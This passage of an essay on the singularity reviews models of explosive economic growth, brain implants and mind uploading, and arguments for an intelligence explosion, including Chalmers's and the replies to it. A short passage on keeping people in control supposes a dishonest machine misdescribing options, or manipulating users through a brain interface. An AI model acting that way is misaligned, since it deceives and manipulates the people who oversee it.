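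The loop depends on extra output turning into extra people. That stopped in rich countries when parents began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that this change can reconcile the enormous acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the roughly constant growth of output per person in the leading economies over the last 150. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* likewise concludes that such models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, and that they produce acceleration again if output once more creates people.

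AI could do the job of those people. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years, and parents don't base the decision to have children on GDP. If software could do the researcher's work, a company could add researchers by buying more computers. Output would then pay for more workers and inventors, who would raise output further. This argument assumes that machines can replace people across nearly the whole economy, including in factories and on building sites, so it is a broader claim than the one about feedback within AI research. It also assumes that the supply of artificial researchers grows at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

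### A smooth curve or a few sudden steps?

The acceleration shows in how long the world economy took to double. *Hyperbolic growth* uses figures assembled by the economist Brad DeLong to list successive doublings since AD 0, which took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken even longer.

Robin Hanson thinks such figures hide a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by abrupt changes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fits three such modes to two million years of estimates. The economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial mode tends toward a doubling every 6.3 years. Growth was therefore about 250 times faster in the farming mode than in the hunting mode, and about 140 times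 faster again in the industrial mode. If the next increase is as large, the economy will double every nine to sixteen days.

That range is sensitive to the doubling time used for industry, which is much shorter than any the world economy has achieved. If we start from the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, the same ratios give about three to five weeks. Hanson expected the change within a century because each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before another took over. The industrial economy has completed about six doublings since 1860. These estimates are based on only two previous transitions, and Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

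David Roodman of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on AI safety, fitted a single accelerating process instead. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. To allow for the lasting effects of chance events such as plagues and wars, he used the mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices, in which each random shock changes the starting point for everything that follows. He then simulated 10,000 possible histories. In some, the economy exploded thousands of years ago, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

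Starting from the actual output of 2019, half the simulated futures became infinite by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of no explosion at all was one in 10^69. Roodman did not offer this as a forecast. The calculation allows for bad luck and for imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. He also gave several reasons to doubt it:

- The model handles the industrial revolution badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time higher than in at least nine out of ten simulations based on the earlier data.
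- Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.
- Real inventions take time to spread, so growth could be stupendous but not infinite.
- When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, a simulated explosion quickly became a collapse.

He concluded that the history points to instability, with a wide range of possible futures, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

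Economic growth since 2019 has not supported the 2047 date. Roodman also drew a simple curve through the data that ends in that year and reaches $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars. The curve implies growth of about 6.4% in 2019 and output of about $122 trillion in 2025. The world economy has actually grown by about 3% a year since 2019, to about $88 trillion.

The ancient data are a further weakness. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400, the assumed cost of bare subsistence per person. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the output series before then is largely population converted into dollars and gives von Foerster's curve very little independent support. A participant who had built such a model admitted in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum discussion of this research, that the data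 are so bad that "fancy math" may not add much to a verbal argument.

Hanson and Roodman would interpret the recent steady growth of 3% differently. It counts against a smooth hyperbola, under which growth should be visibly accelerating by now, but not against a sudden step to a faster rate, since the farming economy also grew steadily until shortly before industry arrived. Hanson's theory is therefore consistent with the recent evidence, but steady growth can't be used to tell when the next step is near.

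### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus (2017) asks what signs should appear before a singularity, which he defines as economic growth above 20% a year. He argues that cheap computing cannot cause it by itself, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". The outcome depends on how easily information can replace labour and other inputs to production.

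Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 12.5% more machinery per worker. If it is below 1, better computers eventually stop raising output, because the scarce inputs limit it. Suppose AI did 95% of all work for free, but the remaining 5% still needed people and nothing could be made without it. Everyone could move into that 5%, and output would rise twentyfold and then stop growing. Spread over forty years, that is about 8% growth a year, which is very fast but well below Nordhaus's threshold.

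When the elasticity is above 1, machines take over a growing share of production. More output pays for more machines, and growth accelerates without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

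His first check concerned consumers. If they spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, the fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and total growth would rise. In American data going back to 1929 the tendency runs slightly the other way and lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production, again for the United States:

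| What should appear before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: it is too close to 1 to tell |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Positive: on the trend since 2000 it reaches 80% in about 2100 |
| An accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
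| A rising share of information capital, such as computers and software, in all capital | Positive, but more than a century from dominance |
| Fast productivity growth in industries that use information technology, if official figures understate its progress | Negative up to 2014 |

The sixth test addresses the claim, made by people in Silicon Valley, that statisticians miss most of the benefits of technology. If computers were improving much faster than official figures show, industries that use them, such as airlines, would have an unexplained rise in productivity. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind.

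These results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about 2100. Nordhaus gets his dates by extending past trends at a steady pace, although the process he is looking for would speed up. The dates also depend heavily on the elasticity, which can't be estimated precisely from the data. In his model, for capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, the effective amount of capital per worker must grow about 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share stays constant however much capital grows.

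The elasticity can also change. Nordhaus says there is no reason for it to stay constant, and past estimates describe machines that could not do most of an office worker's job. An AI that could do the whole job would raise it. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data. The same person still thought the tests counted against a singularity soon, and guessed that the present stagnation would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

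### Has growth run out of great inventions?

The economist Robert Gordon makes the case for slow growth in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because so many of its inventions could happen only once. Running water ended the daily work of carrying it, and electric light brightened the evenings. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly become faster since. He estimates that growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, averaged 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only about 0.6% from 1970 to 2014. Computers and the internet revived it from roughly 1994 to 2004. He also expects an ageing population, stagnating education, inequality and public debt to hold incomes back.

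Gordon's history is strong evidence against the idea that technology has been accelerating everywhere. It shows that productivity growth was mediocre during the most famous decades of computing. It is weaker evidence about what will be invented next, since nobody in 1870 could have predicted the electric motor from the growth figures of the previous fifty years.

His forecast already looks a little low. He expected American output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040, and it grew by roughly 2 to 3% in both 2024 and 2025. That is fast by recent standards, but similar to the average between 1947 and 1973. Two years are also too few to separate the effects of AI and the business cycle.

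Recent models give different estimates of AI's effect on growth mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much AI can do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, at an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. His figures come from studies of early chatbots, and today's systems can do far more. But even if AI took over half of all tasks at the same saving, the gain would be only about 7%.

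That calculation counts each saving once, so it cannot produce explosive growth, however large the share. Davidson considers growth above 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. He gets this rate by assuming that AI replaces workers and researchers so completely that output can buy more of both. Acemoglu's method suits AI that is a useful tool while people remain the scarce resource. It would badly understate the effect of AI that ended that scarcity, but no growth figure published so far shows that such AI has arrived.

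### What national accounts would have to show

A rise in GDP would not be enough evidence at first, because data centres count as output in the year companies build them, even if the computers never do anything useful. A better sign would be output rising much faster than hours worked in industries that buy AI, such as insurance or construction. Capital's share of income should rise for several years in a row, and the stock of machines, adjusted for quality, should begin to grow faster than output. If the loop had closed, the growth rate would then keep rising, from 3% to 5% and 10%, even after the economy had recovered from any recession. Company data, such as figures from the payments firm Stripe, may move sooner but cover only part of the economy.

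The accounts could also miss a lot. They value a free service at zero, and when something becomes very cheap, people may spend so little on it that further improvements hardly affect the total. AI could transform mathematics without visibly raising GDP, so we can use the accounts to test for an economic explosion but not for Vinge's event horizon.

GDP figures are also slow to appear. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow about ninetyfold in three months, but the first official estimate of American GDP for a quarter normally appears about a month after the quarter ends.

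## How would people merge with machines, and would they survive it?

Merging with machines can mean relying on better tools, connecting the brain to a computer, or moving the mind into one. Almost everyone already does the first. More than thirty people have a brain implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and the fastest of them controls a cursor slightly better than most people control a mouse. Nobody can move a human mind into a computer, and philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive it. Musk and Sam Altman have both argued that people should merge with AI to keep up with it. A faster connection between brain and computer would help little with that, because the brain would still be the slow part.

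### From brains in cylinders to "the merge"

The Erewhonian in Butler's novel who treated a spade as a longer forearm left the body as it was, but Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), wanted to replace nearly all of it. He argued that limbs are parasites on people who live mainly by thinking, using nine-tenths of the energy in their food. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, a person would undergo a long operation. Surgeons would put the brain in a short cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and wire its nerves to cameras, microphones and mechanical limbs.

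This would only postpone death, perhaps for a thousand years, because the brain cells would still wear out. Bernal therefore proposed linking minds. He reasoned that surgeons who could connect a nerve to a machine could also connect it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. Linked minds would share memories, and the group would outlive its members. Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves, which Bernal said would not break the continuity of consciousness. He gave no argument for this, though much of the later debate about uploading depends on it. He thought his scheme, or something like it, had "about an even chance" of happening. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*, science-fiction writers drew on the book for decades.

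Hans Moravec thought that putting a brain in a robot body would miss the point. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an adaptation of his book *Mind Children*, objected that it would leave in place "our biggest handicap, the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". He wanted to get the mind out of the brain, and described an operation for doing so:

1. The patient stays awake. A robot surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain and measures the structure and activity of the top layer.
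2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly.
3. The patient presses a button that lets the program's signals override the tissue's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent and removes the tissue.
4. The surgeon does the same with the next layer, and continues until the skull is empty.
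5. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the program gets a new body.

The uploaded person could then think a thousand times faster, keep backups, and send out copies that later pooled their memories. Other versions are less gruesome. *Dualism Through Reductionism* mentions scanning the whole brain in one go. In *Xenology*, the physicist Jonathan Boswell imagines a machine that shares more and more of an ageing patient's thinking over many years, until the body dies and the shared mind continues.

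Vinge's intelligence amplification needed much less surgery. In 1993 he estimated that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess teams of people and computers, and software that would make a group cleverer than its members. He thought the internet and its users might bring about the singularity before anything else.

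In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. The computers would work as additional layers of cortex.

Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), used the word more loosely. He wrote that the merge had already started, since phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He said it might end with electrodes in our brains, or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that was worth $850 million before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*.

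Musk founded Neuralink the year before Altman's essay. He has often said that people with phones are already partly cyborgs, limited by how slowly they type with their thumbs. At a presentation in 2019, he argued that even a friendly AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection between brains and computers would give them the option of merging with it.

These proposals have very different requirements. A better tool only has to make its user more capable. An implant needs safe surgery, electrodes that keep working for years, and software that can interpret the signals. For an implant to supply knowledge or ideas as well, engineers must learn to write information to the brain in a form it can use. Uploading requires recording and reproducing everything that matters about a particular brain.

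### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, was paralysed from the neck down in an accident and received his implant in January 2024. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, the device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Software works out which movement the patient intends and turns it into a command for a computer. The implant sends signals out of Arbaugh's brain and doesn't put any AI into his thoughts, although Vance writes in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine, that he would have AI "fused right into his brain".

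By November 2026 Neuralink had implanted its device in more than thirty people, up from 21 in January. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large late-stage study that companies usually need before asking to sell a device. Silverman (2026) cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental. Academic groups have implanted other devices in several dozen people since the late 1990s.

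Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second, a unit that combines speed and accuracy. Choosing correctly among 900 squares on a screen, for example, counts as just under 10 bits, because 900 is a little less than 2^10. Someone who hits slightly more than one correct square a second therefore scores about 11 bits per second. To compare this with text, we can use the common estimate that English carries about one bit per letter, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At five letters a word, the published results look like this:

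| Task | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, three participants in a Stanford trial, 2017 | – | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Typing by attempted finger movements, academic trial | 22 | about 1.8 |
| Typing by imagined finger movements, Neuralink | up to 40 | about 3.3 |
| Speech, one Neuralink participant | 75 | about 6.3 |
| Ordinary mouse, able-bodied people | – | 8 to 10 |
| Cursor, Neuralink's fastest participant, October 2026 | – | 11.3 |

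The Stanford results come from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, and the 22 words a minute from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's figures for mice and for typing. The speech result, with errors in 5.8% of words, appears in a Russian news report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports the cursor record but cautions that laboratories use different tasks and that the record comes from Neuralink's own publication. The comparison is therefore rough, but implants have clearly gone from much slower than a hand to about as fast, at least for moving a cursor.

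That is a huge gain for someone who can't move, such as Arbaugh, who had previously used a stick in his mouth. It is of little use to a healthy person, who can already use a mouse without brain surgery.

Higher rates may be possible. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant. The company measured this by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The experiment shows how much an implant can record from the brain, not how fast an animal or a person can use it to express a choice.

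Getting information into the brain is harder. Vinge thought in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and placed a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He considered it far harder still to add a fast channel that the brain does not already have, and suggested it might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was developing. Kurzweil's cloud connection would need such a channel in adults. His capillary robots might avoid surgery, but they would still have to create the channel, and nobody has built such a robot.

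### How far away is uploading?

The best brain maps so far are of very small brains or very small pieces of larger ones. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections between them. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

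A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Its volume is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The images of the mouse sample took up about 1.6 petabytes, so images of a whole human brain at the same resolution would fill about two billion one-terabyte drives. Software traced most of the fly's neurons, but people still spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same effort per neuron, a human brain would take some 20 million person-years. Better software should greatly reduce that figure.

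Researchers made both maps from dead tissue cut into thousands of very thin slices. Moravec's surgeon, by contrast, measures living tissue and compares it with the program during the operation. No current technology can do that for single connections across a whole brain.

A wiring diagram also leaves out the exact strength of each connection, how it changes with learning, and what the chemicals that spread between cells are doing. In 1986 biologists published a diagram for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Still, in 2024 the biologist Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a very simple simulation from the fly's connectome, activated the neurons that taste sugar, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in starting to feed. But predicting how flies in general react to sugar is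 much easier than preserving one person's memories.

### Would merging keep people in control?

Altman starts from the premise that superhuman AI will happen unless we destroy ourselves first. If people and machines then both want to be the dominant species, they will conflict, so he thinks it would be best for them to merge into "one team". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly expresses doubt that people can keep their collective grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines faster.

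In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion, which counts against merging with machines through implants. A typist working at 120 words a minute produces ten letters a second, or about 10 bits. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorises one of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 65 bits, in about five and a half seconds, which is roughly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and could just as well use a telephone.

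The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works much faster than this, because the estimate leaves out most of the brain's work in controlling the body. Paradromics puts the coordination of the joints alone at 465 bits per second. This is a good reason to build faster implants for people who want to use a robotic arm or walk again. That speed doesn't help much with supervising a superintelligent machine, which takes deliberate choices, like those of the typist and the cube champion, rather than quick adjustments to movement.

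Suppose a person needs ten seconds to judge a proposal and one second to type the answer, and the machine needs one second to carry it out. Each round takes twelve seconds. A perfect brain implant would eliminate the typing and cut this to eleven. A competitor who lets the machine decide needs only one second a round, so the person with the implant still falls far behind.

Human-computer chess teams of the kind Vinge proposed did well for some years. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters with computers. But chess programs kept improving, and today a human partner adds very little to the best of them.

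A person can stay in charge of a faster machine because choosing among plans takes little information. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 plans, and shareholders control large companies by voting once a year. Neuralink has tested a prototype in which a patient thinks "Hey Neuralink", describes a task, and lets the AI agent Grok operate the computer. Such an arrangement works as long as the machine describes the options honestly and does what the person chose, and in that case a keyboard is enough. A faster connection would not make a dishonest machine honest, and one that could also write to the brain would give the machine a new way to manipulate its user.

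Altman might answer that after a real merger there would be no separate machine to control. But the merger's safety would depend on whose aims the combined mind had, and if the machine did nearly all the thinking, those aims might not be the human's. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI, but he came to doubt it. One of his readers had pointed out that amplification could create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

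Uploading would deal with the speed problem, since an uploaded mind could run as fast as its hardware allowed. But it would keep people in control only if uploads were still people. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity.

### Would the upload be you?

The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that brains and computers differ too much for uploading to make sense. A computer's program is separate from its hardware and can run on a second computer, but a brain has no separate program to copy. Learning changes the brain's cells themselves, and hormones and signals from the rest of the body affect how those cells work.

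These are real differences, but uploading doesn't require the brain to be a computer. Meteorologists can simulate storms, which aren't computers either. The difficulty depends on how much detail a simulation of the brain would need. If it had to include every molecule, no foreseeable computer could run it. An older objection, from the philosopher John Searle, is that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, so a simulated brain need not have a mind. But a simulated calculator really adds, so a simulation can reproduce some things in full. People who disagree about uploading often disagree about whether consciousness is one of them.

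The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that consciousness would survive the gradual replacement of a brain with chips. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour never changes. If he ends up unconscious, his experience must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade little by little. If it fades, then at some stage he looks at a tomato, experiences only a faint pink, and sincerely says it is bright red, although his reasoning is sound. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the experience would not fade.

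His conclusion is persuasive if we grant that the chips are perfect and that a person who reasons normally could not be so wrong about his own experience. The second assumption is an intuition, and we couldn't check it with Moravec's button. The parts of the brain that produce speech would get the same signals from the program as from the tissue, so the patient would report no difference whether or not his experience had changed.

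Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. In a 2010 paper, Chalmers imagined replacing 1% of a brain with digital parts each month for a hundred months. If the person survives each replacement, then the fully digital person at the end is still the same person. The weak point is the assumption that the person survives each step. Similarly, removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but after enough removals there is no heap.

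Chalmers also gave an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a scanner copies your brain without harming it. You still exist, so the copy must be someone else. If the scanner had destroyed your brain, the copy would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see why your death would make that copy you. Chalmers had no settled view of personal identity, but he thought gradual uploading was the safest method.

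Moravec said that both copies would be you. Strictly speaking, they can't both be the same person as the original, since they would then be the same person as each other, even though they could be on different planets thinking different thoughts. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that we should care about whether someone in the future continues our memories, intentions and character. This can be true of two people at once, and to a greater or lesser degree. Many people find this hard to believe when they imagine being the one left in the chair.

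Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning to people who want to merge with AI that "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." Enhanced people might therefore end their lives without knowing it. Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the new parts do exactly what the old neurons did, whereas people who want to merge with AI hope to become much cleverer.

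In the same article, Kurzweil takes the opposite view, that expanding how we think is what makes us human. Growing up partly supports him. A forty-year-old knows and wants very different things from the four-year-old she once was, and we still say that she survived. But Moravec's uploads change far more. They put off boredom, enlarge their memories and exchange experiences with other minds until, by his account, they mostly remember things that happened to other people. He accepted that identity would then lose its present meaning. Schneider's warning applies much more strongly to these uploads than to someone with an implant that moves a cursor, though neither she nor anyone else can say how much change a person can survive.

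Anyone who uploaded in order to live forever would have trouble surviving as the same person. Vinge thought that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. If it kept growing, he doubted it would feel much kinship with the person it had once been.

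## Would machines that improve themselves cause an intelligence explosion?

Machines that improve themselves would cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement sped up research by more than enough to offset the remaining problems getting harder. I. J. Good assumed this in 1965 without stating it. Economists express the condition as a number, r, which must be above 1 for AI research to keep speeding itself up. Several estimates for software are slightly above 1, but they are uncertain and apply only if AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back. According to two papers from September 2026, AI was not yet speeding up its own development enough to cause an explosion, though the effect was growing.

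### The speed explosion

The simplest version of the argument is about speed. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed after every two years of research. If AI systems do the research and run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years. The second requires the same amount of work, but the AI systems now run twice as fast and finish it in one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the machines would become infinitely fast after four years.

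Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, calls this a speed explosion, to distinguish it from an explosion of intelligence. Either could happen without the other. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- AI does all the research.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of work, however good the chips already are.
- Faster thinking shortens every part of the job, including building factories and testing chips.
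- Physics sets no limit on speed.

Yudkowsky's starting point was also disputed. In November 1996 Eugene Leitl replied on the extropians' mailing list that computers were already near saturation, because the rate at which they could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He was too pessimistic, as computing power per dollar has kept growing since. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

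As in Ord's example, the infinity disappears if each round takes some minimum time. Suppose that making each new generation of chips takes three months that faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 27, 15, 9, 6 months and so on, but never less than three. Most of the explosion remains, since speed still grows a thousandfold in six and a half years, compared with just under four years without the delay.

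Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a version in which the number of machine researchers grows instead of their speed. He used c for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and set it to 1 for the human community alone. Computing power per dollar is x, which also starts at 1, and R is yearly spending on machine researchers:

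- dc/dt = R·x
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set A to 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

- dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes the growth hyperbolic. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), he calculates that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget by 99% delays the date by only 17 years. The exact solutions are each about a tenth of a year shorter.

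Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 brains' worth cost $100 billion. After forty years of prices halving every four years, the same hardware would cost $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, his equations would reach infinity about eleven years later, in about 2036. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold first. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, cars, nuclear power, space rockets and computers in a single year.

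He admitted that cheaper computing depended on technologies nobody had yet discovered, for which he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He didn't discuss a more important assumption in his equations, that research never gets harder. Doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate of x, however much they have already discovered.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted to state the argument for an intelligence explosion so clearly that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

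1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, within centuries.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

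Chalmers gave two reasons for expecting AI. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. He argued that AI would lead to AI+ because at least one way of making AI will be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method. Learning algorithms are usually extendible, but he pointed out that human reproduction is not, because improving the act of conception doesn't produce more intelligent children.

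The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound. Good's argument lacked this assumption, so the gains could shrink until intelligence levelled off.

Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a relatively small difference in ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing of importance. The example shows that a little extra ability can matter enormously at one step, but an explosion needs many steps, and the example doesn't show that the next one will be just as productive.

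The thesis also assumes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers conceded that if the thesis holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restated the argument without using the concept of intelligence. The new version requires only an ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and that brings other abilities with it. Programming might be one such ability. When Chalmers presented the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three but still has no scale for measuring the differences between them.

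Chalmers then sorted the possible obstacles into three kinds:

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that explodes may not bring others with it. Machines might become superb programmers without getting any better at science or at making peace.
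- **Manifestation obstacles.** A disaster or a shortage of energy may intervene, or people or machines may decide not to build the next generation.

He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but that the most likely obstacle overall was a decision to stop. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not prevent research on self-improving machines, because a foreign power might then develop them first.

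### The replies to Chalmers

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 replies, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted about four contributors who thought a singularity likely and about seven who rejected the idea outright.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the most important objection, that the improvements might shrink and approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions ruled this out, because each machine in the series has to exceed its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but McDermott can then ask why we should expect such a series to exist, and the answer depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers said that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on it.

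He also argued that even if machines stopped improving when they were only slightly more intelligent than the best humans, hundreds of them running at enormous speed might achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This would come close to an intelligence explosion without requiring any mind far better than ours.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom attacked the argument from evolution. They argued that intelligence may be so unlikely to evolve that it appears on almost no planets. Any beings who wonder about the odds would still live on a planet where it had evolved, so our own existence is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Chalmers largely accepted this and relied mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

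The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require one. If human brains are ordinary computers in this sense, so are mouse brains, which leaves plenty of room for differences in intelligence within the class.

Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was improving too, so superhuman intelligence would come in any case. Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

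Chalmers thought one of the most interesting responses came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In this parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains can only learn so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an intelligence explosion without evidence that AI research differs from teaching.

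### When does research speed itself up?

Economists use a simple model of research to make the disagreement precise. If A is the level of technology and S is research effort, then

- dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. At β = 0, a given team produces the same percentage improvement every year, as in Solomonoff's model. At β = 1, the yearly improvement is constant in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage.

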